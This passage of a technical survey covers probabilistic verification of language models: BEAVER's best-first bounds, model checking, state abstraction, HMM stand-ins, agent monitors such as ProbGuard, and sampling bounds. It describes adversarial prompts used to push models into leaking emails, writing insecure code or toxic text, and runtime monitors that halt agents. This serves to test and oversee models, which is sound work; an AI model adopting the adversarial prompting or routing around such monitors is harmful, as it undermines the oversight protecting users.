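A search can extend whichever partial output is currently most probable, update the bounds as it goes, and stop when they are narrow enough or the budget runs out. This avoids having to choose a threshold before knowing how much probability the finished tree will cover. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, works this way. They first posted it in December 2025, and the results below come from their November 2026 revision.

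### How the search works

BEAVER stores a tree of partial outputs and a frontier, which is the set of leaves that have no verdict yet. The frontier starts with only the empty output. Each step takes the most probable leaf from the frontier. If the leaf is a complete output, the oracle gives a verdict without a forward pass. If it is incomplete, one forward pass returns its possible continuations, which join the frontier.

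The result is an interval for the probability that an output satisfies the property:

- The lower bound is the total probability of the complete outputs that the oracle has accepted.
- The upper bound is the lower bound plus the total probability of the frontier.

These are the same bounds as for a truncated chain, with the frontier in place of the sink states. Expanding a leaf changes neither bound, because the probabilities of its continuations sum to the leaf's probability. The interval narrows only when a sequence gets a verdict, so both bounds are valid after every step. The search stops when no leaf on the frontier has probability above a tolerance ε, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes.

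Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model asked for a shell command that lists all files, including hidden ones. The property forbids `rm`, `chmod` and `/etc/passwd`, and ε is 0.08. The first forward pass assigns a probability of 0.60 to `ls`, 0.15 to `echo`, 0.12 to `rm`, 0.05 each to `chmod` and `cat`, and 0.03 to an empty answer.

| Forward passes so far | Latest steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
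|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand the empty output | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Expand `ls` and `ls -la`, accept both as complete commands (0.18 and 0.30) | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | Expand `echo`, `rm`, `echo ~` and `rm -rf`, accept `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 | 1 |
| 8 | Expand `rm -rf /home`, reject it as a complete command (0.09) | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The search ends here because none of the eight remaining leaves has a probability above 0.06. Their probabilities sum to 0.33, which is the width of the interval.

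If a text that breaks the rule can never become acceptable, the oracle can also check incomplete outputs. In the example, it would reject `rm` and `chmod` after the first forward pass, saving three passes and lowering the upper bound to 0.83.

The search also stops without checking some outputs that are already complete. These are four of the eight remaining leaves, and they include the empty answer and `rm` on its own. Checking them takes only four oracle calls and no forward passes, and narrows the interval from 0.58–0.91 to 0.66–0.88. If at least 90 percent of outputs must obey the rule, the wider interval is inconclusive, but the narrower one shows that the model fails.

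Expanding the most probable leaf first is equivalent to running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with −log p as the length of each step. If the oracle checks only complete outputs, the first one it rejects is therefore the most probable violation, here `rm -rf /home`. Spieker and colleagues run Dijkstra's algorithm on their finished chains for the same purpose.

### A limit that does not contain V

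Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search that starts from the empty output and expands one sequence per forward pass can reach a tolerance ε in fewer passes than best-first search. Any such search has to expand every incomplete sequence with a probability above ε, since otherwise that sequence or one of its prefixes would still be on the frontier. Best-first search expands exactly these sequences. Because a sequence is never more probable than its prefixes, once the most probable leaf has a probability of ε or less, so does every sequence beneath the frontier.

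The argument that limited Spieker and colleagues' trees with a path floor also limits the number of such sequences: the probabilities of all prefixes of one length sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. The search expands prefixes of lengths 0 to L − 1, which gives

number of forward passes < L/ε.

For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, this is 32,000 passes, whether the vocabulary has a thousand tokens or 150,000. A path floor of ε with no per-token threshold would produce the same tree as best-first search. But best-first search does not require choosing ε in advance, because a run to ε = 0.0001 first builds the trees for 0.01 and 0.001.

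The theorem concerns the size of the largest remaining leaf, not the width of the interval, so the search it proves optimal may not give the narrowest bounds for a fixed budget. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that the output always ends after B but has thousands of continuations after A. After two passes, best-first search has expanded the empty output and A, and has resolved almost none of the probability. Expanding B instead of A would have resolved 0.4, although there is no way to tell this before running the model on B.

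### Evenly spread probability

The tolerance applies to each leaf separately, so the leaves' total probability can be large. If a model has 1,000 equally likely first tokens and ε = 0.001, every leaf has a probability of exactly 0.001 after the first pass. This meets the tolerance, so the search stops with bounds of 0 and 1. With a slightly smaller ε, it would need another 1,000 passes to expand these tokens.

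As with a path floor, entropy shows in advance whether this is likely to happen. A tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits, which a model with an entropy of 0.5 bits per token reaches after about 20 tokens.

### Where vocabulary size still costs time

Each expansion can add up to V leaves to the frontier, which BEAVER keeps in a priority queue. With V = 150,000, 2,500 expansions could add 375 million leaves, which would take up 375 gigabytes at Wadhwa and colleagues' estimate of 1 kilobyte per leaf.

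BEAVER therefore limits each expansion to 500 tokens and 99 percent of the probability, and discards the least probable leaves when the frontier exceeds 10,000 leaves. It counts all discarded probability towards the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid for the full distribution. However, the interval between them cannot become narrower than the total discarded probability.

In the experiments, each expansion added an average of 1.7 to 6.4 leaves, depending on the task, and the average tree took up at most about 5 megabytes. The cuts removed between 0.15 and 2.4 percent of the probability. Lowering the frontier limit to 1,000 raised the share removed for Qwen3-4B to about 5 percent, but changed the verdict for at most 6 of 300 prompts. Two runs with identical settings differed by as much, because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds therefore hold strictly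 only for the probabilities returned in one run.

The 99 percent rule can also discard sequences that are more probable than the tolerance. If one token has a probability of 0.992 and another has 0.008, the rule keeps only the first, and BEAVER never returns to the second, although 0.008 is eight times a tolerance of 0.001. The rule is acceptable for deciding whether a failure has a probability above 10 percent, but too coarse for ruling out failures with a probability of one in a thousand.

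### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task:

- **Privacy:** the model must not output any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron emails.
- **Insecure code:** the model completes a C or C++ file, and a rule-based detector looks for security flaws.
- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify must give every prefix of the answer a toxicity score below 0.5.

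A prompt is risky if the upper bound proves that more than 10 percent of outputs break the rule, and safe if the lower bound proves that about 90 percent or more obey it. All other prompts are open. A "safe" prompt can still fail almost one time in ten. All prompts include adversarial instructions that push the model to break the rule, so the counts do not describe ordinary use.

| | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
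|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Tolerance ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Budget per prompt | 500 passes | 2,500 passes | 2,500 passes |
| Average passes used | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
| Average time per prompt | 3.5 s | 133 s | 123 s |
| Risky, all models | 768 of 1,500 | 592 of 1,500 | 969 of 1,500 |
| Safe, all models | 641 | 214 | 218 |
| Open, all models | 91 | 694 | 313 |

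These times are for 32 prompts running at once on one H100 graphics processor, or two for the largest model. A full set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes. On the code task, the language model accounted for 90 percent of the time. On the toxicity task, the classifier accounted for 73 percent, because BEAVER called it on every text in the tree, which took roughly 26 milliseconds per text. Managing the tree took less than 1 percent on both tasks.

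Almost half of the code prompts remained undecided, and a larger budget of passes would have decided few of them. Only 126 of the 1,500 searches ran out of passes, so for at least 568 of the 694 undecided prompts, the search had already reached the tolerance ε. Deciding more of those prompts would require a smaller ε.

The results are consistent with a limit that does not depend on V. Gemma 3's vocabulary is 1.7 times as large as Qwen3's, but Gemma-3-12B needed 1,085 passes per code prompt and Qwen3-4B needed 1,131. On toxicity, Gemma needed 595 and Qwen 560. The comparison is not controlled, since the models also differ in size and training.

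(Wadhwa and colleagues also apply the search to random samples of prompts and reasoning chains, which adds statistical uncertainty to the results.)

### The sampling baseline

For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a verifier that draws complete outputs at random. For each new output, it adds the output's exact probability to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound. Its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's, but it has to run the model for every token of every draw, and repeated outputs don't tighten the bounds.

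On privacy, BEAVER and the sampling verifier reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier used 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses. On code, BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with about a third fewer passes. On toxicity, it proved 7.6 times as many risky with less than a quarter of the passes.

Much of BEAVER's advantage on toxicity probably comes from checking incomplete outputs. Once a prefix is toxic, BEAVER can reject all of its continuations together, while the sampling verifier collects them one by one. For Gemma-3-12B, the average upper bound fell to 0.317 with BEAVER and only to 0.954 with sampling. The baseline sampling verifier does not stop at the first toxic prefix and subtract the probability of the whole prefix, although a sampling verifier could do so.

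The factor of 7.6 also does not apply to ordinary statistical estimates. A budget of 2,500 passes can generate about 78 outputs of 32 tokens. If 50 of these were toxic, there would be little doubt that the model produces toxic text more than 10 percent of the time. The sampling verifier might still fail to reach a verdict on the prompt, because 50 specific outputs can have a tiny total probability.

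### Smaller tolerances and other selection rules

The ablations, in which Wadhwa and colleagues changed one setting at a time, show how expensive narrower bounds are. For Qwen3-4B, they ran all 300 prompts per task down to ε = 0.0001 with a much larger budget:

| Task | ε | Risky / safe / open | Average width | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 100 / 24 / 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
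| Insecure code | 0.001 | 104 / 53 / 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 108 / 93 / 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 48 / 134 / 118 | 0.268 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 53 / 144 / 103 | 0.224 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 54 / 151 / 95 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Dividing ε by ten takes five to seven times as many passes, which is less than the tenfold increase in the L/ε limit. The number of passes is also far below that limit, which is 320,000 for the smallest tolerance. But the interval narrows slowly. On toxicity, it loses only about 0.045 of its width each time ε is divided by ten. If this continued, reaching an average width of 0.1 would take more than 100,000 passes per prompt.

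Lowering ε never changed a risky or safe verdict, and most of the code prompts it settled were safe. It is therefore reasonable to run all prompts with a large ε first and continue with a smaller ε only for those still undecided.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tried two rules for choosing the next leaf. The first draws a leaf at random in proportion to its probability. The second, similar to rules in game-playing programs, favours branches where the search has already found violations or has explored little. With the same stopping rule, the first used 1.4 to 2.4 times as many passes as best-first search, and the second 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. The number of risky prompts changed by at most two.

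However, both rules settled more code prompts as safe. For Qwen3-4B, best-first search found 54 safe prompts with 1,131 passes each, and the rule that favours violations found 73 with 1,472. Interpolating between the tolerances in the table suggests that best-first search would have found fewer than 60 with 1,472 passes. The best rule for reaching a tolerance may therefore not be the one that settles the most prompts.

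The choice of oracle can matter as much as these settings. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the toxicity classifier's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The bounds are valid at both cutoffs but apply to different properties.

### Reopening cuts in an existing chain

Spieker and colleagues start with a chain built using thresholds, then expand some of the branches that were cut. Their iterative method adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a tool checks a simplified version of a system. If the tool finds an error that cannot occur in the real system, it adds the detail needed to exclude that error and checks again.

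In each round, the version for language models ranks all cut tokens by the probability of reaching the prefix times the probability of the token, the same ranking as in best-first search. It then reopens the five highest-ranked cuts, adds the new branches to the chain and runs PRISM again. It stops when the probability of reaching LOW_PROB, the sink for unlikely tokens and paths, is at most 0.001, or after a fixed number of rounds.

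The table shows the median probability of LOW_PROB for 50 parts, before refinement and after five rounds, for five versions of the manufacturing planner:

| Training data | Before | After five rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.929 | 0.919 | 1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.396 | 0.313 | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.163 | 0.120 | 26 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.048 | 0.035 | 27 percent |
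| 70 percent | 0.027 | 0.021 | 22 percent |

Refinement hardly helped the version trained on 1 percent of the data, which spreads its probability most widely. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such a model needs a lower threshold per token instead of more rounds. But five rounds reopen only 25 cuts per part, which is few for chains that average 934 states. Each reopened cut lowered the median unresolved probability by about 0.0004. Even if later cuts helped as much, halving it would take more than a thousand of them. That may be feasible for such a small model, but not if PRISM runs after every five cuts. It would be faster to reopen hundreds of cuts per round, or to add up the probabilities of the leaves without a model checker.

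### Partial exploration in model checking

Model checkers for other systems have long avoided building the parts that hardly affect the result. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes algorithms that simulate runs through a system and use them to improve bounds on the probability of interest, without storing the full system. (A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some steps depend on a choice as well as on chance.) Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues guided the simulations with a search method from machine learning in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018). One of the selection rules Wadhwa and colleagues tested is similar to this method.

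These tools rely on simulation because many paths can lead to the same state, so the probability of reaching a state is not known when the tool first finds it. STAMINA, the tool that lowers its threshold step by step, adds to a state's estimated probability each time it finds another path there. In a prefix tree, only one path leads to each state, so the state's exact probability is known as soon as it is found, and a sorted queue can replace the simulations.

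Neupane and colleagues compared STAMINA with INFAMY, a tool that explores everything up to a fixed depth. For a server that polls 20 stations in turn, STAMINA needed 113,000 states and 107 seconds, while INFAMY needed 31 million states and 25 minutes. On a small problem, though, choosing which states to build can take longer than building all of them. With 12 stations, STAMINA still built the smaller chain, but it took 24 seconds and INFAMY took 3.

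Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, define more precisely which part of a system is worth building. An ε-core is a set of states that the system leaves with a total probability below ε. They prove that a set is an ε-core exactly when, for every target, the probability of reaching the target without leaving the set is within ε of the true probability of reaching it. This limit on total probability is much stricter than BEAVER's tolerance, which applies to each leaf separately. In the example with 1,000 equally likely first tokens, BEAVER stops after one pass at ε = 0.01, while a 0.01-core must contain at least 991 of the tokens.

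A core can be tiny when most states are improbable. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, a core with ε = 10⁻⁶ contained 766 of the model's 4.7 million states, and finding it took one second, compared with two minutes for building the full model. For a file-transfer protocol, allowing more retries enlarged the full model from 2,933 to 261,323 states, but the core stayed at about 1,440. Adding tokens that a language model almost never uses should likewise have little effect on the core's size. For a wireless network, however, the core was the entire model of 345,000 states, and finding it took nine times as long as building the model.

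Křetínský and Meggendorfer also show that finding the smallest core of a Markov decision process is NP-complete, so practical tools compute a small core that may not be the smallest. A core does not depend on the property, so it can be reused for other queries. BEAVER's tree can be reused in the same way if the oracle checks only complete outputs. If BEAVER stops at rejected prefixes, the tree lacks their continuations, which another property might need.

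*Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) describes PET, a current tool for partial exploration with guaranteed bounds. PET reads systems written in the PRISM language, so a language model's probabilities would have to be in the file before the search begins, which loses the benefit of exploring only part of the system. The core algorithm needs only a start state and a function that returns the successors of any state. A forward pass is such a function, so the algorithm could run directly on a language model, with the total unresolved probability as the stopping rule.

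## Merging states and using smaller models

Truncation and best-first search shrink the tree by omitting outputs. Merging many partial outputs into one state, or replacing the language model with a simpler model, can also make the chain smaller. Either change can make it practical to check much longer outputs, but usually without guaranteed bounds.

### When merging is exact

Lumping, also known as probabilistic bisimulation, merges states without changing the answer to any PCTL formula. It groups states into blocks so that all states in a block have the same labels and, for every block C, the same total probability of moving into C in one step. The probabilities of individual tokens may differ as long as these totals match. Each block becomes one state in the merged chain.

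In the three-token example, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after the output a. Suppose that after c they were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both outputs would then lead to a text with b with probability 0.1 and to a text without b with probability 0.9. For the query "b appears", the 13 states would form four blocks:

- the empty output;
- a and c;
- the six outputs that contain b;
- aa, ac, ca and cc.

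The merged chain gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28, the same as the full tree.

In the original example, however, b has a probability of 0.3 after c. The outputs a and c therefore need separate states, even though the property doesn't distinguish them, since neither contains b. This is why grouping tokens by their meaning for the property fails. The openings "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that" both lack a gendered word, but a language model may well give "she" different probabilities after them. Merging them would erase the difference that a bias check measures.

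To find the blocks, a tool starts with one block per label and keeps splitting any block whose states have different probabilities of moving to some block, until no such block remains. Storm can do this, and Holtzen and colleagues note that it often does so in tool competitions. But the tool needs the transition probabilities first, so lumping saves no forward passes or oracle calls. It also merges few states above the last layer of a prefix tree.

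### Intervals make an inexact merge sound

States with different transition probabilities can still be merged if the chain records the range of those probabilities. An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. If a and c are merged in the original example, the probability that b comes next lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The model checker computes the result for the lowest and highest permitted values, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28 and 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.44. The true value of 0.30 must lie between these results because the limits cover both merged states.

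The uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose one state stands for all prefixes without b, and the next token is b with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03. After L tokens, the probability that b has appeared lies between 1 − 0.99^L and 1 − 0.97^L:

| L | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.141 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.456 | 0.274 |
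| 50 | 0.395 | 0.782 | 0.387 |

The upper bound uses the worst prefix at every step. A real text may pass through one such prefix and then twenty harmless ones, but merging the states removes the distinction between them. The interval narrows again only when both bounds approach 1.

With a real language model, the limits would usually be far apart. If the property is that "York" appears, the state for "no York so far" includes prefixes that end in "New", after which "York" can be very likely, and others after which it has almost no chance. The interval for the probability that "York" comes next then runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and after a few tokens the result is almost uninformative. Giving prefixes that end in "New" their own state removes this case, but the original state still includes other prefixes after which "York" is likely, such as a half-finished list of English cathedral cities.

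The limits must also hold for every prefix in the block, including those the model has not been run on. Limits taken from a sample of prefixes are only estimates, so the bounds computed from them are not proved.

### Clusters of hidden states

Prefixes can also share a state when they produce similar hidden states, which are the network's internal numbers. Researchers first used this for recurrent networks, an older design that carries a single vector from each step to the next. *DeepCruiser* (2018) compresses these vectors and divides the compressed space into regions that serve as abstract states. *DeepSeer* (2023) groups similar vectors into clusters instead of dividing the space into intervals, as the earlier tool DeepStellar does.

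Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, extend the approach to large language models:

1. Run the model on a collection of texts and record the hidden states at each token. In Llama 7B these are 131,072 numbers per token, 4,096 from each of 32 layers.
2. Compress them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Divide the compressed space into grid cells or clusters.
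4. Count how often the texts move from one cell to another, and turn the counts into transition probabilities.
5. Attach an average score to each cell, such as how truthful the answers passing through it were.

Song and colleagues use the resulting chain to detect abnormal behaviour. They tested three models on seven datasets with 180 combinations of settings. For adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the model, the area under the ROC curve reached 83 percent. This means the detector ranked a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

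This supports using the chain as an alarm, but an alarm can be useful without accurate probabilities. Song and colleagues measure the chain's quality in several ways, including the share of test states absent from the training data. None of these measures bounds the difference between a reachability probability computed on the chain and the language model's own. The transition probabilities also describe the whole text collection, not the prompt someone wants to verify.

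Clustering hidden states suits recurrent networks better than transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. If two texts produce exactly the same hidden state in a recurrent network, any continuation has the same probability after either text. A transformer also reads stored results for earlier tokens at every step, so two texts can have the same hidden state at their last token, and the same next-token probabilities, but different probabilities one token later.

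Smaller clusters reduce the error, but their number can grow very quickly. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of an abstraction with a given number of states. Under this bound, halving the typical distance between real and abstract trajectories takes 2^m times as many states, where m is the dimension of the set of trajectories, or about a thousand times as many for m = 10. The theorem covers deterministic systems, so it does not apply directly to sampled text, but the grids in LUNA also grow exponentially with dimension. With ten divisions per dimension, a grid has a thousand cells in three dimensions and ten billion in ten.

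### A hidden Markov model as a stand-in

A hidden Markov model is a much simpler text generator. At each step it is in one of h hidden states and emits a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. It then moves to another hidden state at random. Its future depends only on the current hidden state, whatever tokens it has emitted, so there are h cases to consider instead of V^L histories. (These hidden states are just numbered states, unlike the vectors inside a neural network.)

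For example, suppose state X emits b with probability 0.1 and state Y emits it with probability 0.4. After each token, the model stays in its current state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to the other. With one token left, the probability that b appears is 0.1 from X and 0.4 from Y. With two tokens left, the probability from X is 0.1 + 0.9 · (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.4) = 0.244. Each further token requires one more such calculation per state, regardless of how many outputs are possible.

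In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) train a hidden Markov model on samples from a language model. Their system, Ctrl-G, expresses the property as a finite automaton, which reads one token at a time and stores only the information needed to check the property. For "the phrase 'gets cold' appears", the automaton needs three states: nothing yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. Ctrl-G then works backwards through the steps and computes the probability that the output will satisfy the property from each pair of hidden state and automaton state.

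For outputs of length L and an automaton with m edges, this takes time proportional to L · m · h². The vocabulary matters only in a preliminary step, which adds up each hidden state's emission probabilities for the tokens on each edge. With k automaton states, the total is roughly

L · m · h² + k · h · V.

Ctrl-G uses h = 32,768. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its hidden Markov model has about 2 billion parameters, half for moves between hidden states and half for emissions. The "gets cold" automaton has six edges, so at L = 20 the first term is about 130 billion operations and the second about 3 billion. A graphics processor can do these operations in seconds. The full prefix tree at the same length would have about 10⁹⁰ outputs. Enlarging the vocabulary to 150,000 tokens would raise the second term only to about 15 billion.

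The result is exact for the hidden Markov model but can be wrong for the language model. Ctrl-G was built for steering text, where such errors matter less. It multiplies each token's probability under the language model by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the output will still satisfy the constraint. In a story-writing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, all outputs satisfied their constraints. Averaged over the constrained tasks, 92 percent of continuations both satisfied the constraint and were rated good by human judges, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4. The perfect success rate is not evidence that the estimates are accurate, because any estimate that is zero exactly when the constraint can no longer be satisfied would achieve it. The quality ratings suggest that the estimates are good enough for steering.

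Verification needs a limit on the error. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any property differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average difference between an output's log-probability under the language model and under the stand-in, over outputs sampled from the language model. With natural logarithms, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 this way requires D ≤ 0.0002, or 0.00001 per token at L = 20. If the difference averages 0.1 per token, D reaches 2 after 20 tokens and the limit is 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The real error may be much smaller, but this inequality cannot prove it.

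Training a stand-in for a particular task can bring it closer to the language model. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G's method to mathematical reasoning, which differs strongly from ordinary text. It trains its hidden Markov model on continuations of 2,000 prefixes from a mathematics dataset, and this specialization improved control. For verification, though, training can take as many samples as it would take to estimate a probability accurately without a stand-in. Zhang and colleagues trained their story-writing stand-in on 5 million samples. With the same number from a single prompt, simple counting would estimate a probability of 1 percent to within about 0.01 percentage points. A stand-in is therefore more attractive when it can serve many prompts.

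### States of the task instead of tokens

When a language model acts as an agent, the property being checked often concerns its actions rather than its wording. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models whose states record the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". One transition between these states can cover thousands of tokens.

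*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), from the group behind LLMChecker, checks language model agents in an environment described by a Markov decision process. The tool turns each state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

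In the Frozen Lake task, the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the stock market task, it must avoid losing all its money and shares. For comparison, the researchers also trained small networks on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | Decision-maker | States | Probability of failure | Time |
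|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0.97 | 13 s |
| Frozen Lake | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 0.98 | 15,276 s |
| Frozen Lake | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Frozen Lake | Reinforcement learning | 14 | 0.18 | under 1 s |
| Stock market | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 0.15 | 678 s |
| Stock market | Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 0 | 133 s |
| Stock market | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | unknown | unknown | over 5 hours |

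The number of states depends on the task and the chosen actions, but not on the vocabulary size V or the length of the answers. Frozen Lake has at most 17 states, one for each cell and one for the end of the game. Running the language model takes nearly all the time. Llama took about a second per state, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took about 15 minutes.

Mistral's zero means that it never fell in, but it never reached the goal either. Getting from the start to the goal takes at least six moves and so at least seven states, and Mistral's chain has only four reachable states. Interpreting a zero therefore requires checking what else the chain contains.

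These probabilities are exact only under narrow conditions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always gets the same answer and all the randomness comes from the environment. Each prompt also contains only the current state, without the history that most agents keep. To include the language model's own randomness, one could build a small prefix tree at each state and add up the probabilities of the answers that correspond to each action. This is feasible when the answer is a single word, but not when the model first writes pages of reasoning.

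If nobody has a model of the environment, a program can estimate the whole chain from records of past runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that reduces each moment of a run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. With n questions there are at most 2^n states. The tool counts the moves between states, and PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

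In tests with a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, warnings at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour from 41 to 14 percent of tasks. The share of completed tasks fell from 59 to 48 percent.

ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee that limits its error at a stated confidence, given enough traces. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces each. The range is wide because small errors in the transition probabilities can grow much larger in the final result for some chains than for others. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 traces per task, so the guarantee does not cover their results, though they do show that the monitor is useful.

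More traces would not correct a bad choice of abstract states. The guarantee assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say that it does not cover an inadequate abstraction. For example, a robot that has left the kitchen to fetch a parcel may be more likely to return than one that has started cleaning upstairs, but an abstraction can put both in the same state.

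*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers tests for this assumption. Its tool, TraceToChain, groups an agent's steps into clusters, fits a chain, and checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. It also compares predicted and observed times to success. The researchers fitted chains to half of the traces from seven controlled agent set-ups and compared them with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. They haven't yet applied the tool to raw traces from standard benchmarks of coding and customer-service agents. Passing the tests makes a serious dependence on history less likely but doesn't rule it out.

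The assumption also gives the method its advantage over simple counting. If a chain has separate states for each step and uses the raw frequencies, its probability of failure by step 20 equals the share of traces that failed by then. A learned chain gets more information from the same traces only by treating a state at step 3 and the same state at step 15 as equivalent.

### Storing a regular chain compactly

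Decision diagrams introduce no error, but a diagram of the transition table needs at least one end node for every distinct probability. In the example of factories that decide each day whether to strike, almost every combination of factories has its own joint probability. Holtzen and colleagues found that the diagram for ten factories has 1.9 million nodes.

Their tool, Rubicon, avoids this by translating the chain into a program in Dice, a probabilistic programming language. The program splits each day into yes-or-no choices, one per factory, so n factories need 4n distinct probabilities instead of 2^n. Dice then builds a diagram of the successful paths. Paths that reach the same state with the same number of days left can continue in the same ways, so the diagram can store those continuations once. For a fixed set of states, the diagram's size therefore grows only linearly with the number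 of days.

A prefix tree has neither kind of regularity. A program could split the choice among 150,000 tokens into 18 yes-or-no choices, but their probabilities would differ after every prefix, so almost nothing would repeat. No two paths meet in the same state either. Computation that grows only linearly with the number of steps doesn't help, because the number of states grows as V^L.

Tessa, a newer tool, uses graphics processors instead of diagrams. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains*, store the current probability of every joint state in a multidimensional array, or tensor. They compute each step with array operations instead of storing a table of all transitions. For 12 components with three states each, the array has 531,441 entries, while a full transition table would have 282 billion. The next table compares Tessa's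 speed with that of the fastest rival on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Hardest instance that a rival solved | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | over 100 times as fast | about 40 times |
| Weather Factories | over 100 times | over 100 times |
| Herman's protocol | over 100 times | over 300 times |

Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since the competing tools ran on an ordinary processor. Tessa's running time still grows exponentially with the number of components. Li and colleagues recommend it for dense chains, where most states can move to many others. The array must fit into the graphics processor's memory, which was 11 gigabytes in their tests.

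The last layer alone of a full prefix tree with V = 150,000 and L = 2 would need 180 gigabytes if stored as an array. Truncation would make most entries zero, but a dense array stores the zeros too. Even if the array fitted in memory, Tessa would speed up only the backward pass, which already takes little computation on a tree.

Unlike a prefix tree, Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model uses the same h × h table of transition probabilities at every step. The whole calculation therefore consists of large matrix operations, which graphics processors do well.

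## Sampling outputs instead of enumerating them

Statistical model checking estimates a probability without building a chain or a tree. The language model generates complete outputs, the oracle checks each one, and the analyst reports the share of failures with a margin of error and a confidence level. The result is never certain, but the number of samples needed does not depend on how many outputs are possible.

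### How many samples are enough

Let p be the true probability of failure and p̂ the share of failures among n independent outputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. This gives ln 40 / 0.0002 = 18,444.4, which rounds up to 18,445 samples. Raising the confidence to 99 percent increases this only to 26,492 samples, but lowering the error to 0.001 at 95 percent confidence increases it to 1.8 million.

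Neither V nor L appears in the formula. A larger vocabulary only makes each forward pass somewhat slower, and each extra token adds one pass per sample. At V = 150,000 and L = 5, the 18,445 samples take about 92,000 passes, compared with 5.1 × 10²⁰ for the full tree. At 1,000 tokens per output, the samples would take about five hours at a thousand passes per second. Sampling also works without token probabilities, so it can test a model through an interface that returns only text.

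### Clean samples still allow failures

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, which makes it wasteful when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For x failures in n samples and confidence 1 − α, the lower limit is the value of p at which x or more failures would have probability α/2. The upper limit is the value at which x or fewer would have probability α/2. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

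1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

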